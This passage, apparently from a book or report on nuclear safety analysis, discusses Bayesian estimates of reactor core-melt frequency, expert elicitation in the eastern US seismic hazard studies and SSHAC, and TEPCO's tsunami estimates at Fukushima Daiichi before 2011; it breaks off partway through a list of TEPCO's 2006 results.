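Bayes' theorem gives a rule for combining what engineers know about a reactor with the accident record. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes her beliefs about the accident rate before she sees the record. She then multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the actual record at each possible rate, and rescales the result to get her updated distribution, the posterior.

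For accident rates, analysts often choose a gamma distribution as the prior because the arithmetic becomes very simple. A gamma prior works like an imaginary record of *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years, and its mean is a/b. The number *a* is called the shape, and a small shape means great uncertainty. After *n* real accidents in *T* real reactor-years,

posterior mean = (a + n) / (b + T).

Suppose an analyst accepts the Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year as her mean but is very unsure of it, so she chooses a gamma prior with a shape of 0.5. This prior is equivalent to half an accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Adding the US record of one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years gives 1.5 accidents in 15,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is double her original estimate. Her 90% range shifts from between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 5,200 to between 1 in 85,000 and 1 in 3,800.

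The result depends on how sure she was and which accident record she uses. With the same mean but a shape of 5, her prior would be equivalent to observing five accidents in 100,000 reactor-years, and Three Mile Island would raise her estimate only to 1 in 17,500. If she starts from the vaguer prior but uses the worldwide record, her estimate becomes about 1 in 8,700 with the three well-known accidents, or 1 in 4,700 with Raju's six events.

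Whether a single accident is counted can change the estimate as much. In January 1984, Harold Lewis, who had chaired the review panel, published a short paper, *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*. He took an approximation of Rasmussen's results as his prior and updated it on the observation that no commercial reactor had yet had a core melt. His mean estimate fell by a factor of two to four. Three Mile Island had happened almost five years earlier, but engineers did not yet know how much of its core had melted. In the example with the vaguer prior, treating the US record as free of core melts would give 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

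### Apostolakis and Mosleh's estimate of 1979

*Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence* (Apostolakis and Mosleh, 1979) was the first well-known attempt to combine the operating record with expert opinion. Apostolakis and Mosleh built their prior from the record, including near misses, and then treated the Reactor Safety Study as the opinion of an expert whose credibility they had to judge. After considering the study's critics, they decided that it had most likely underestimated the core-melt rate by a factor of ten.

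Norman Rasmussen cited their analysis to Congress on 26 February 1979, a month before Three Mile Island, as support for his own study. Two statisticians then attacked it. One of them, Martz of Los Alamos, argued in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency* (1979) that the analysis had swapped the roles of the data and the opinion. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the two together and their order doesn't change the product.

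*Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency* (Easterling, 1980) traced the main problem in Apostolakis and Mosleh's estimate to their prior. The record then consisted of 310 US reactor-years with no core melt, and they had counted the Browns Ferry fire as 0.03 of a core melt. They wanted a cautious prior and chose a gamma distribution whose mean of 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year made it look pessimistic. Because its shape parameter was only 0.12, it put half its probability on rates below about 1 in 60,000 and 5% on rates below 1 in 13 trillion. They treated the expert evidence as equivalent to one core melt in 6,667 reactor-years. When they calculated the most likely rate, the prior had the same effect as adding *minus* 0.88 core melts in 120 reactor-years, which cancelled most of the one core melt from the expert evidence. The resulting rate was 1 in 56,000,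 close to the Reactor Safety Study's own figure, although they had started by assuming that the study was probably wrong by a factor of ten.

In *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"* (1980), Apostolakis and Mosleh conceded that their prior gave too much weight to very low rates, but pointed out that this had affected the mean much less than the most likely value. The critics' version of the prior changed the most likely rate eightfold, to 1 in 7,000 reactor-years, but moved the mean only from 1 in 5,900 to 1 in 3,400. The US rate since then, one accident in about 5,070 reactor-years, lies between the two means. One accident is too few to validate either, but both are closer to the observed rate than the 1 in 12,000 implied by the Reactor Safety Study.

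Apostolakis and Mosleh mainly defended their method by saying that it had forced them to state their judgments in numbers, which allowed Easterling to show exactly where they had gone wrong. This defence seems right, since Easterling needed only one page, whereas the Lewis panel spent a year on the Reactor Safety Study and still could not say whether its estimates were too high or too low.

### Near misses as evidence

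Core melts are too rare to show whether reactors are getting safer from one decade to the next, but near misses, which analysts call precursors, are much more common. For each precursor, the analyst takes the failures that actually occurred as given and uses an event tree to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Adding up these chances and dividing by the reactor-years gives an estimate of the core damage frequency:

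core damage frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …) / T.

In 1982, Minarick and Kukielka analysed incidents at US plants between 1969 and 1979 as precursors to core damage, and the NRC has continued this work in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) uses standardised plant models, which make it practical to analyse precursors at many plants.

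The probabilities in the formula are judgments. Rasmussen's team gave the Browns Ferry fire a 1 in 300 chance of leading to a meltdown, while Apostolakis and Mosleh put the chance at 3 in 100. Averaged over 310 reactor-years, the first figure adds about 1 in 93,000 per reactor-year to the core-melt rate, and the second adds about 1 in 10,000. The first contribution is small compared with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of the total rate, while the second is about twice that estimate.

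A precursor study therefore provides only a partial check on PRA. It improves on PRA by replacing calculated frequencies for the early steps of an accident with observed ones, but it usually takes the later steps from the same kind of tree it is supposed to test. It also misses any warning analysts do not recognise. The leaking nozzles at Davis-Besse would have looked harmless to anyone who believed, as the NRC's staff did, that boric acid left only dry crystals.

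### Statistical studies after Fukushima

After the meltdowns of 2011, several researchers set aside engineers' fault and event trees and worked from past accidents alone. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, asked how much the disaster should change the expected frequency of accidents, and found little consensus. The answer depends partly on how Fukushima is counted. The world had about 14,400 reactor-years of experience at the time. On the narrow count, the observed rate rose from 1 in 7,200 reactor-years to 1 in 2,900 if Fukushima is three accidents, or 1 in 4,800 if it is one. The disaster gave people new information about how safe other reactors might be, although those reactors had not changed.

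In *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, Ha-Duong and Journé (2014) reconstructed the accident record from published literature and did not measure frequency in reactor-years. In a random sample of five years, they found a 14% chance of at least one accident somewhere in the world at level 7, the most severe on the International Nuclear Event Scale, and a 67% chance of at least one at level 4 or above. The 14% figure rests on only two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and averages over decades when the world had far fewer reactors than it has now.

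Raju aimed to test the industry's figures rather than estimate the true rate. He was responding to claims about reactors planned or built in India, where a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had put the chance of an accident at "1-in-infinity". Areva gave a core damage frequency of about 1 in 1.4 million for its European Pressurised Reactor, Westinghouse gave 1 in 2 million for its AP1000, and officials of India's nuclear operator gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

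Raju started with a flat prior, which treats every accident rate up to some high cutoff as equally likely, and updated it with the worldwide accident record up to 2012. Even with assumptions that favoured the industry, the probability that the true rate was as low as 1 in 10 million was about 4 in a trillion trillion. He reports that the conclusion holds if safety improved exponentially over time or varied between regions.

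The average core damage frequency of the reactors in the record was clearly far higher than 1 in 10 million. But the manufacturers had made their claims about new designs, and a poor record for Soviet reactors of the 1980s is only indirect evidence about a Westinghouse reactor designed decades later. The record is better suited to judging the method of calculation. If engineers had used similar methods to calculate very low rates for older reactors, and those reactors then melted down much more often, a new calculation deserves less trust. Showing this would require comparing each plant's own estimate with its later record, which Raju did not do.

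His flat prior also matters more when the claim is less extreme. It makes a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000 ten times as likely beforehand as a rate below 1 in 10,000, even though it sounds neutral. With this prior and the US record, the posterior probability that the true rate is as low as 1 in 21,000, roughly the average estimate for current US plants, is about 2%. Most of this apparent refutation comes from the prior, because at that rate there was still a 21% chance of at least one US core melt by now, so Three Mile Island was hardly a surprise.

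Because there have been few meltdowns, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) also studied smaller accidents in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. They collected 174 accidents at nuclear energy facilities, including mines and fuel factories, between 1946 and 2014. Each had killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of property damage. They converted the consequences to dollars, counting cleanup, lost output and $6 million for each death, and concentrated on accidents costing more than $20 million because reports of smaller ones are less complete.

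The frequency of these costly accidents fell substantially from the 1970s and then levelled off after Chernobyl at 2 to 3 per 1,000 reactors per year, or about one a year worldwide. Their sizes also changed. After Three Mile Island the median loss fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the largest losses became much larger. Wheatley and colleagues fitted the later losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than *x* is

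P(loss > x) = (x / $20 million)^−0.55.

An accident ten times as costly is therefore only about 3.5 times as rare. With an exponent this small, the formula gives an infinite average loss unless one sets a maximum, and a single disaster can cause more damage than all the others combined. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the damage in the database. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, but acknowledged "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

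*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* had drawn a similar contrast from 99 events, concluding that calculated frequencies were about 100 times too low for accidents costing over a billion dollars. This finding concerns a different part of PRA from the core-melt figure, because an assessment can be roughly right about how often cores melt and still badly underestimate the worst losses, for instance by leaving out the cost of evacuating towns. A core melt can also harm almost nobody, as happened at Three Mile Island.

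### Whether the record refutes the method

Raju concluded that the record rules out the industry's analyses with very high confidence. M. V. Ramana, a physicist and critic of nuclear power, has also argued that accidents have been far more frequent than such calculations imply. Raju adds that the industry's behaviour in debates over liability shows that it does not believe its own numbers. The estimates of Wheatley and colleagues imply that Fukushima cost about $166 billion. At Areva's rate, the expected cost of such an accident would be under $120,000 a year per reactor, a trivial sum for a power company. Raju's argument about liability is only suggestive, however, because a company that trusts the estimate may still refuse liability for a very unlikely loss that would bankrupt it.

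In the conference talk *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014), George Apostolakis, by then an NRC commissioner, defended PRA. He compared one core-damage accident in 3,839 US reactor-years, or 2.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a mean of 4.7 per 100,000 from the risk assessments of 61 US reactors. He gave the gap little weight because the observed rate treats Three Mile Island in 1979 and a reactor operating today as interchangeable. After Three Mile Island, US plants had to improve their backup feedwater systems, relief valves and operator training. After Fukushima, they had to prepare for natural disasters beyond those in their original designs. Similarly, four US presidents were assassinated in 211 years, which makes the job about 48 times as deadly as firefighting, but nobody would use that figure for a modern president. Apostolakis and Mosleh had made a similar argument in *Reply to "On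 the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency"* (1979), saying it would be inappropriate to treat Three Mile Island as "just another statistical point".

The fall in the frequency of costly accidents suggests that the repairs helped. But someone who discards the accident because reactors have changed must also discard the safe years before it. That leaves roughly 4,500 US reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a core melt, which by the rule of three excludes only rates above about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year. The low estimate for current plants would then depend almost entirely on the trees. Worldwide, the 6,000 or so reactor-years since Fukushima without another meltdown are mild evidence of improvement. The chance of going that long without one is about 8% if Raju's six events represent the earlier rate, or 28% if only the three famous accidents count.

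Defenders also argue that most assessments never covered everything that could happen. Wheatley and colleagues report some specialists' view that comparing PRAs with all accidents is unfair, because many PRAs deal only with failures inside the plant or only with normal operation. This could explain Fukushima, where a tsunami that the operator had discounted caused the accident, but not Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, which both began inside the plant. The argument also does not apply to Areva's and Westinghouse's figures, which include external hazards. An assessment that leaves out floods may be useful to an engineer, but it does not give the chance that the core will melt, which regulators and the public want to know.

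The sociologist John Downer has argued that experts routinely explain accidents away to protect confidence in their calculations. They say that the reactor was an unusual design, that the operators broke the rules or that engineers have since fixed the fault. Any of these can be true, and Chernobyl's design was unusual, but an expert who accepts such an excuse after every accident makes the method impossible to refute. Apostolakis came close to doing this when he said that PRAs "do not 'predict' the future" but inform decision makers about possibilities. A core damage frequency of 1 in 21,000 implies that 94 reactors will have a core-damage accident about once in 226 years. It is hard to see why a regulator should compare that figure with a numerical limit if it is not a prediction.

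A fairer test would require the analyst to say before any accident which reactors and hazards the estimate covers, and how many accidents would show that it was wrong. Operating experience could realistically refute the lowest estimates but not confirm them. To confirm Westinghouse's figure of 1 in 2 million per reactor-year from operation alone, AP1000s would have to run for about 6 million reactor-years without core damage, which would take a fleet as large as today's more than 14,000 years. But if a hundred AP1000s ran for 50 years, that figure implies only a 1 in 400 chance of any core-damage accident, so a single accident would be strong evidence against it.

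## Two conflicting earthquake estimates for nuclear plants in the eastern United States

Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that nobody had properly analysed the risk of an earthquake causing a meltdown. In the 1980s two groups of specialists addressed part of that problem by estimating how often the ground at plants east of the Rocky Mountains would shake hard enough to threaten a reactor. They used much the same evidence, but their mean estimates for most sites differed widely, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

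The region has had few large earthquakes to learn from. The most famous one badly damaged Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, and a century later seismologists still did not understand what causes earthquakes in the East. In November 1982 the US Geological Survey wrote to the NRC recommending new studies of how likely large earthquakes were along the eastern seaboard. The Survey had reconsidered whether an earthquake like Charleston's could strike there again or elsewhere on the coast, according to a 1997 review by the National Research Council, which is part of the National Academy of Sciences and unrelated to the NRC. If it could, some plants might not be strong enough to withstand it.

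### How analysts build a hazard curve

A hazard curve gives the exceedance probability for each strength of shaking at a site. Engineers usually measure shaking by its peak acceleration, as a fraction of the acceleration of gravity, g. The analyst first maps source zones, areas within which she treats earthquakes as equally likely everywhere. For each zone she estimates how often earthquakes of each magnitude occur and how large they can get. She then needs a ground-motion model, which gives the range of shaking to expect from an earthquake of a given magnitude at a given distance. The yearly rate of shaking stronger than *x* is

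rate(shaking > x) = Σ (rate of earthquakes of magnitude m at distance r) × P(shaking > x, given m and r),

added up over all zones, magnitudes and distances.

Suppose that a zone produces a magnitude 5 earthquake once in 100 years, a magnitude 6 once in 1,000 and a magnitude 7 once in 10,000, and that these have a 1%, 10% and 50% chance, respectively, of shaking the plant harder than 0.2g. The yearly chance of such shaking is then 1 in 10,000 from magnitude 5 earthquakes, 1 in 10,000 from magnitude 6 and 0.5 in 10,000 from magnitude 7, which together amount to about once in 4,000 years. Magnitude 7 earthquakes account for a fifth of the total, but the 300 years of local records may well not include one.

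To estimate the rates of large earthquakes, seismologists use the Gutenberg-Richter relationship,

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m,

where N(m) is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m. The number *a* sets the overall level of activity, and *b* sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. In the example *a* is 3 and *b* is 1. Because most recorded earthquakes are small, the estimate for large ones depends heavily on extending the line, and a small error in its slope matters a great deal at magnitude 7.

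### The Livermore and EPRI studies

The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government laboratory, to estimate the earthquake hazard at all 69 eastern plant sites. It also recommended that the industry make an independent estimate, and a group of electricity companies paid EPRI to do so. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994), an NRC report, describes how Livermore and EPRI used experts. A committee that later reviewed both studies added details about the ground-motion work.

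| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 69 | 56 |
| Source zones and earthquake rates | 11 experts working individually | 6 teams of geoscientists |
| Ground motion | 5 experts, each with a preferred set of models | A few analysts, who weighted three models |

Livermore paired every seismicity expert with every ground-motion expert, giving 55 combinations, and randomly sampled from each pair's ranges to build an overall distribution for each site.

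Both groups ranked the sites in roughly the same order of hazard, but Livermore's mean estimates of the chance of strong shaking were consistently higher. A company could therefore have used either study to decide which of its plants to strengthen first, but whether a regulator judged earthquakes a serious threat at all would have depended on which study it used.

Livermore compared the studies in 1987 and found three technical reasons for the gap. The two groups used different ground-motion models and different values for the smallest earthquake to include, and only Livermore corrected for local soil conditions. The National Research Council pointed out that these differences did not explain why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs.

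### Why the mean follows the highest expert

The medians of the two studies were much closer than the means. Part of the reason is that one high estimate can dominate an equal-weight average, as in the earlier example of five experts judging a containment. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. Their combined answer depends on the rule for combining them:

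| Rule | Combined estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 1 in 4,800, or about 2 in 10,000 |
| Geometric mean with equal weights | 1 in 40,000 |
| Mean with a weight of 1 in 100 for the fifth expert | 1 in 50,000 |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 |

The equal-weight mean is about 20 times the median. It is correct if the fifth expert really has a one in five chance of being right, but being one of five panel members is poor evidence of that.

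One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts had this kind of effect. The Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1996), first issued in 1992 for the government's own nuclear sites, call this person only expert 5. A reviewer of a draft complained that including expert 5 raised the approximate mean acceleration at a given probability by 25 to 40%. The department decided to use the median curves from both studies and to leave expert 5 out of Livermore's. Its working group also rejected the mean curves of both studies as a single basis for design or risk assessment. The department found that, even with expert 5 included, the two medians generally differed by less than a factor of two, with the largest differences at sites on soil.

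Removing an expert is risky once the results are known, because people are more likely to question a judgment that makes a plant expensive to defend than one that makes it look safe. Using the median avoids the argument over whom to exclude, but ignores how high the highest estimates are. In the example, the median would be the same if the fifth expert had said 1 in 10.

### Asking the same experts again

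In 1992 and 1993 Livermore questioned its experts again, because work at the Department of Energy's sites had suggested better ways of asking about uncertainty. In the 1980s the seismicity experts had filled in questionnaires giving values of *a* and *b* for each zone, with a range for each value. But the two numbers are linked. In the earlier example, raising *a* from 3 to 3.5 and *b* from 1 to 1.1 leaves the rate of magnitude 5 earthquakes unchanged at one every 100 years. Raising *a* to 3.5 while lowering *b* to 0.9 gives one every 10 years, and makes a magnitude 7 earthquake 16 times as likely. A seismologist would see that the historical record rules out so many magnitude 5 earthquakes, but a computer that draws *a* and *b* separately will include such combinations, which push up the mean.

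The second time, Livermore interviewed each expert in person and asked directly how many earthquakes to expect, with upper and lower bounds, at two magnitudes. One was 3.75, and the other was three quarters of the way from 3.75 to the largest earthquake the expert thought likely in the zone. Before the interview, each expert received graphs comparing the observed earthquakes with the rates implied by the expert's own answers from the 1980s. Sobel reports that the experts' preferred values changed little but their uncertainty fell substantially at all magnitudes.

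The laboratory also changed its questions about ground motion. In the 1980s the experts had supplied whole models. This time, after a workshop on the latest research, they gave a range of shaking for specific cases, such as a magnitude 5 earthquake 10 kilometres away.

At 0.2g, the mean hazard fell by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. The new earthquake rates alone reduced it by a factor of about 5, and the new ground-motion estimates by a factor of 1 to 10. The mean fell this much mainly because the experts gave less weight to extreme possibilities. But the ground-motion workshop also presented new research, so the change in method may not explain the whole fall.

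The revised estimates for the Arkansas Nuclear One plant show that the choice between mean and median still mattered, especially for the strongest shaking:

| Peak acceleration | Median chance per year | Mean chance per year | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05g | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 790 | 2.4 |
| 0.15g | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 3.6 |
| 0.31g | 1 in 96,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 4.7 |
| 0.51g | 1 in 440,000 | 1 in 73,000 | 6.1 |
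| 1.02g | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 580,000 | 10 |

### The SSHAC rules for using experts

In early 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Robert Budnitz, who had served on Harold Lewis's panel, chaired it, and George Apostolakis was one of the other six members. The sponsors first wanted the committee to reconcile the two studies, but the members decided that guidelines for future studies would be more useful.

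Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, concluded that the estimates had differed because of procedure rather than technical disagreement. The strongest evidence for this is Livermore's second round, in which many of the same experts gave nearly the same best estimates as before, yet the mean fell sharply. But the committee chose not to investigate what had gone wrong in either study. The NRC's *Issue 194*, a review of later hazard estimates, notes that Livermore's revised figures were still systematically higher than EPRI's between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year, the range that usually matters most for reactor risk.

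For the most difficult and controversial questions, the committee recommended a panel led by a "technical facilitator/integrator", a role usually filled by a team of two or three people. Panel members study the same data and hear proponents defend rival models, then must evaluate all the models instead of promoting their own. Each member gives a personal estimate with its uncertainty, then estimates what the whole community of informed specialists would say if it had gone through the same process. The facilitator combines these answers and takes responsibility for the result, while outside reviewers follow the work from the beginning.

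The panel has to agree only on how to represent the range of scientific opinion about earthquakes. Budnitz and colleagues found in trial workshops that this was much easier than agreeing about the earthquakes themselves. It also gave them a way to handle outliers. In an earlier study, one expert had been certain that a whole region of the United States would suffer earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, which means total destruction. On a panel of five, an equal-weight average would give that view a weight of one fifth. In their 1998 summary, *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, Budnitz and colleagues suggested that the view should get a weight of 1 in 100 if even the outlier agrees that only one seismologist in a hundred would hold it.

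The committee still preferred equal weights and expected that enough discussion would usually justify them. It considered equal weights appropriate when panel members were equally credible, had the same information and fairly represented the wider community. NUREG-1150 had also given its experts equal weight, but as a fixed rule. Budnitz and colleagues warned that under such a rule one indefensibly high estimate can dominate the average and produce a result that nobody on the panel believes.

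The committee advised facilitators not to bother reducing the weight of an expert whose estimate was unusually low, because doing so would barely affect the mean. This is mathematically sound, but it means that the remedy of adjusting weights will usually lower the estimated hazard. A panel that represents scientific opinion accurately can still be wrong about earthquakes, because it will repeat any mistake that most specialists share.

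The National Research Council (1997) appointed a panel, which included Norman Rasmussen, to review the committee's work. The Council praised the facilitator's role and the separation of proponents from evaluators, but was not sure that experts could judge what their whole community thought. It found some of the recommended statistics more sophisticated than the data justified, and suggested that combining opinions by judgment might be at least as valid as using a formula. It also complained that the committee had not explained in detail how it drew its lessons from earlier studies, which makes it harder to check the claim that procedure was to blame.

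An early use of the process was at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the Department of Energy wanted to bury nuclear waste. A panel of ten specialists estimated the chance that molten rock would break into the repository. Their combined mean, published in 1996, was about 1.5 in 100 million per year, with a 90% range from roughly 1 in 2 billion to 1 in 20 million. Federal rules allowed the department to ignore events with a chance below 1 in 100 million per year. Because the mean was slightly above this cut-off, the department had to analyse what an eruption would do. A modest change in the experts' answers, or in how they were averaged, could have removed volcanoes from the safety case.

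### Estimates rise again

In 1998 Livermore carried out the first full trial of the SSHAC rules on nuclear plants, applying them to the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee and the Vogtle plant in Georgia. At Watts Bar, the acceleration with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being exceeded rose from 0.28g to 0.45g, while the mean hazard at Vogtle fell a little. The Watts Bar estimate rose mainly because the new analysis treated eastern Tennessee as a distinct source zone. In 1992 Livermore had improved the way its experts expressed uncertainty about earthquake rates, but it had not asked them to redraw their zones.

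The NRC's staff roughly calculated the effect on the reactor. Their estimate of the yearly chance that an earthquake would damage the core rose from about 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. It rose only to 1.8 in 100,000 when they took into account that much of the extra shaking was too rapid to do much harm to buildings. In 2003 they decided that plants in the area needed no further action.

Two years later the staff reopened the question for the whole region. The NRC's *Issue 199* explains that the agency's guide for new plants used a reference probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. This was the median chance, based on 29 eastern sites, of shaking stronger than a plant must withstand and still shut down safely. Preliminary work by the Geological Survey in 2004 suggested a higher figure for those sites, 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion models.

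That increase tests the ranges the experts gave in 1993. At Arkansas Nuclear One, Livermore's 85th percentile for shaking of 0.15g to 0.25g was between five and seven times its median. If the correct median there rose by a similar factor, it would be near the old 85th percentile, which the experts had given about a 15% chance of being exceeded. For one site this would be a mild surprise. But an error in a ground-motion model affects all 29 sites at once, as a common-cause failure would, so it does not average out across them.

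In 2010 the NRC estimated the risk for 96 eastern reactors, found that none had an earthquake core damage frequency above 1 in 10,000 per year, and concluded that the plants remained safe. But 1 in 10,000 is the agency's benchmark for core damage from all causes, so a reactor close to it from earthquakes alone would exceed it with only a small added risk from fires, equipment failures and human error. At a number of plants the estimated frequency had risen by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year. Under the agency's guide on licence changes, staff would generally have refused a change that added that much risk. The calculation also relied on plant studies from the 1990s, many of which did not include a core damage frequency for earthquakes.

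### North Anna and the re-evaluation after Fukushima

On 23 August 2011 a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck central Virginia, about 11 miles from the North Anna nuclear plant. Both reactors shut down automatically and the plant lost its connection to the grid, but emergency generators supplied power. The peak acceleration in one direction was about twice the 0.12g the designers had assumed for structures on rock. Inspectors found no significant damage to safety equipment, and the NRC allowed the plant to restart in November.

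If 58 eastern sites had each operated for 30 years before the earthquake, they had accumulated 1,740 site-years. At 1 in 100,000 per site-year, the chance that at least one site would exceed its design level in that time was about 2%. At the revised figure of 6 or 7 in 100,000, it was about 11%. The earthquake therefore favours the higher estimate by roughly six to one. But it is only one event, and the calculation treats all sites as average, although some were much more exposed than others.

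North Anna is also mild evidence that plants can survive shaking beyond their design level. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff expected a properly designed plant to melt down in no more than 1 in 100 earthquakes at its design level. One plant's survival cannot confirm that figure, especially since the shaking was brief and much of it was at high frequencies, which do less damage to large structures.

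The Fukushima disaster five months earlier had already put pressure on the NRC to re-examine natural hazards. In March 2012 it ordered every US plant to recalculate its earthquake hazard with current methods. By then EPRI, the NRC, the Department of Energy and the Geological Survey had worked together on a single set of estimates to replace the competing ones. Owners had to do further work if the new hazard was higher than the plant's design level. The NRC eventually required full earthquake risk assessments from 18 sites. It also asked 34 sites for a quicker check of the equipment that would protect the reactor core, and 15 plants had to make modifications as a result. The NRC has since reviewed all the risk assessments it received and closed the matter at each of those sites. Pilgrim, Indian Point and Palisades deferred theirs because they were due to close permanently.

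The NRC revised its rules for experts again in 2018. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* draws on studies in countries including Switzerland, South Africa and Japan, and focuses on a simpler version of the process than the full facilitator-led panel. Analysts should now capture the range of "technically defensible interpretations" rather than the views of the wider technical community, as the 1997 version required. This partly addresses the National Research Council's doubt, because experts no longer have to guess what absent colleagues would say, but someone still has to judge which interpretations are defensible.

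Outliers remain a problem even when computers do most of the averaging. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps* shows mean and median maps from the 2023 US national earthquake model side by side. According to its notes, a few extreme combinations of assumptions can dominate the mean hazard.

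## Tsunami estimates for Fukushima Daiichi before 2011

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled 12 of the 13 emergency generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had been estimating the highest tsunami to expect there since 1966. Its estimates ranged from 3.1 to 15.7 metres above the local reference sea level, and TEPCO built its defences to the lower ones. The table gives the main figures from the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 assessment of the disaster.

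| Year | Highest water level | Basis | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Tide record of the 1960 Chilean tsunami | Put the seawater pumps at 4 m and the main buildings at 10 m or higher |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | New method from Japan's civil engineers | Raised pumps and made buildings more watertight |
| 2008 | 15.7 m | Government forecast of an earthquake off Fukushima | Asked the civil engineers to review the forecast |
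| 2008 | 9.2 m | Model of a tsunami in the year 869 | Asked for the same review and surveyed old sediments |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The 2002 method with newer sea-floor and tide data | Raised pumps again |
| 2011 | 13.1 m at the shore, 15.5 m on the site | The actual tsunami | |

### The design height and the 2002 method

When TEPCO applied to build the plant, it looked for the highest tsunami on record nearby and chose 3.122 metres, the level at a port 50 kilometres to the south when waves from an earthquake in Chile arrived in 1960. TEPCO cut the site, a cliff about 30 metres high, down to 10 metres, partly to reach bedrock and partly to make pumping up seawater for cooling cheaper. The tsunami engineers Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) remark in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that giving the estimate to the nearest millimetre created a false sense of accuracy.

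Engineers in 1966 had little choice but to use historical records. Computer simulation of tsunamis became available only gradually from about 1970, according to Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT, 2026). The useful records covered about 400 years, but nuclear plants normally have to withstand events that occur about once in 10,000 years. A 400-year record has a 67% chance of missing a tsunami that occurs on average once in 1,000 years.

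In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights. Its users simulate many possible earthquakes, varying the position, depth and angle of each fault, and design for the highest wave. The society divided the sea off eastern Japan into eight zones and gave each a largest earthquake based on that zone's history. The highest wave in TEPCO's 145 simulations was 5.7 metres, from a magnitude 8 version of a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima. TEPCO's assessment filled one page, according to Salon's *Fukushima's tsunami plan was a single page* (2011).

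*A PRA Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake and Tsunami* (Epstein, 2011) reports that the method's design tsunamis were on average twice as high as the historical ones. This safety margin only helps if the simulations include the right earthquake, and they included none in the deep trench off Fukushima because nobody had a record of a large one there. By the rule of three, 400 years without such an earthquake exclude only rates above about 1 in 130 per year.

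Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, report that Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, neither commissioned nor reviewed any tsunami simulations for the plant. In 2011 the plant's licence still gave the tsunami height as 3.1 metres.

### The government's earthquake forecast

In July 2002, five months after the civil engineers published their method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion interpreted the same gap in the record differently. It judged that a large earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. It estimated a 20% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 somewhere along the trench within 30 years, which is about one every 130 years. Such an earthquake would break roughly a quarter of the trench's length, so if all parts are equally likely to break, one would occur off Fukushima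 about every 500 years.

Data could not settle the disagreement between the civil engineers, who assumed that each stretch of the trench would produce earthquakes like those it had produced before, and the Headquarters, which assumed that similar stretches could produce similar earthquakes. The society did not add the forecast to its design method. It examined the question in a separate study of tsunami probabilities that began in 2003, according to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011). The forecast therefore had no effect on the design height while that study continued.

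### Probabilities from a questionnaire

The society's study used logic trees. Each fork is a question on which specialists disagree, such as where large earthquakes can occur, how big they get or how often they happen. The analyst gives each answer a weight, and the weights at a fork add to one. Each path through the tree produces a hazard curve, here for water level instead of shaking, whose weight is the product of the weights along the path. The spread of the curves shows the epistemic uncertainty, and their weighted average is the mean curve.

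*Logic-tree Approach for Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis* (Annaka, Satake and Sakakiyama, 2007) describes how the engineers sent tsunami and earthquake experts a questionnaire to get weights for the rival hypotheses, and used historical data to estimate the error in calculated wave heights. A questionnaire is quick, but unlike the SSHAC panels on American earthquakes, it does not make experts defend their answers to one another.

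TEPCO tried out the method on the Fukushima coast. It presented the work in July 2006 in *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* (2006), a conference paper by Sakai and colleagues. Two of the results are known:

- The mean chance of a tsunami above 10 metres, the ground level of the four reactors nearest the southern end, was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year.
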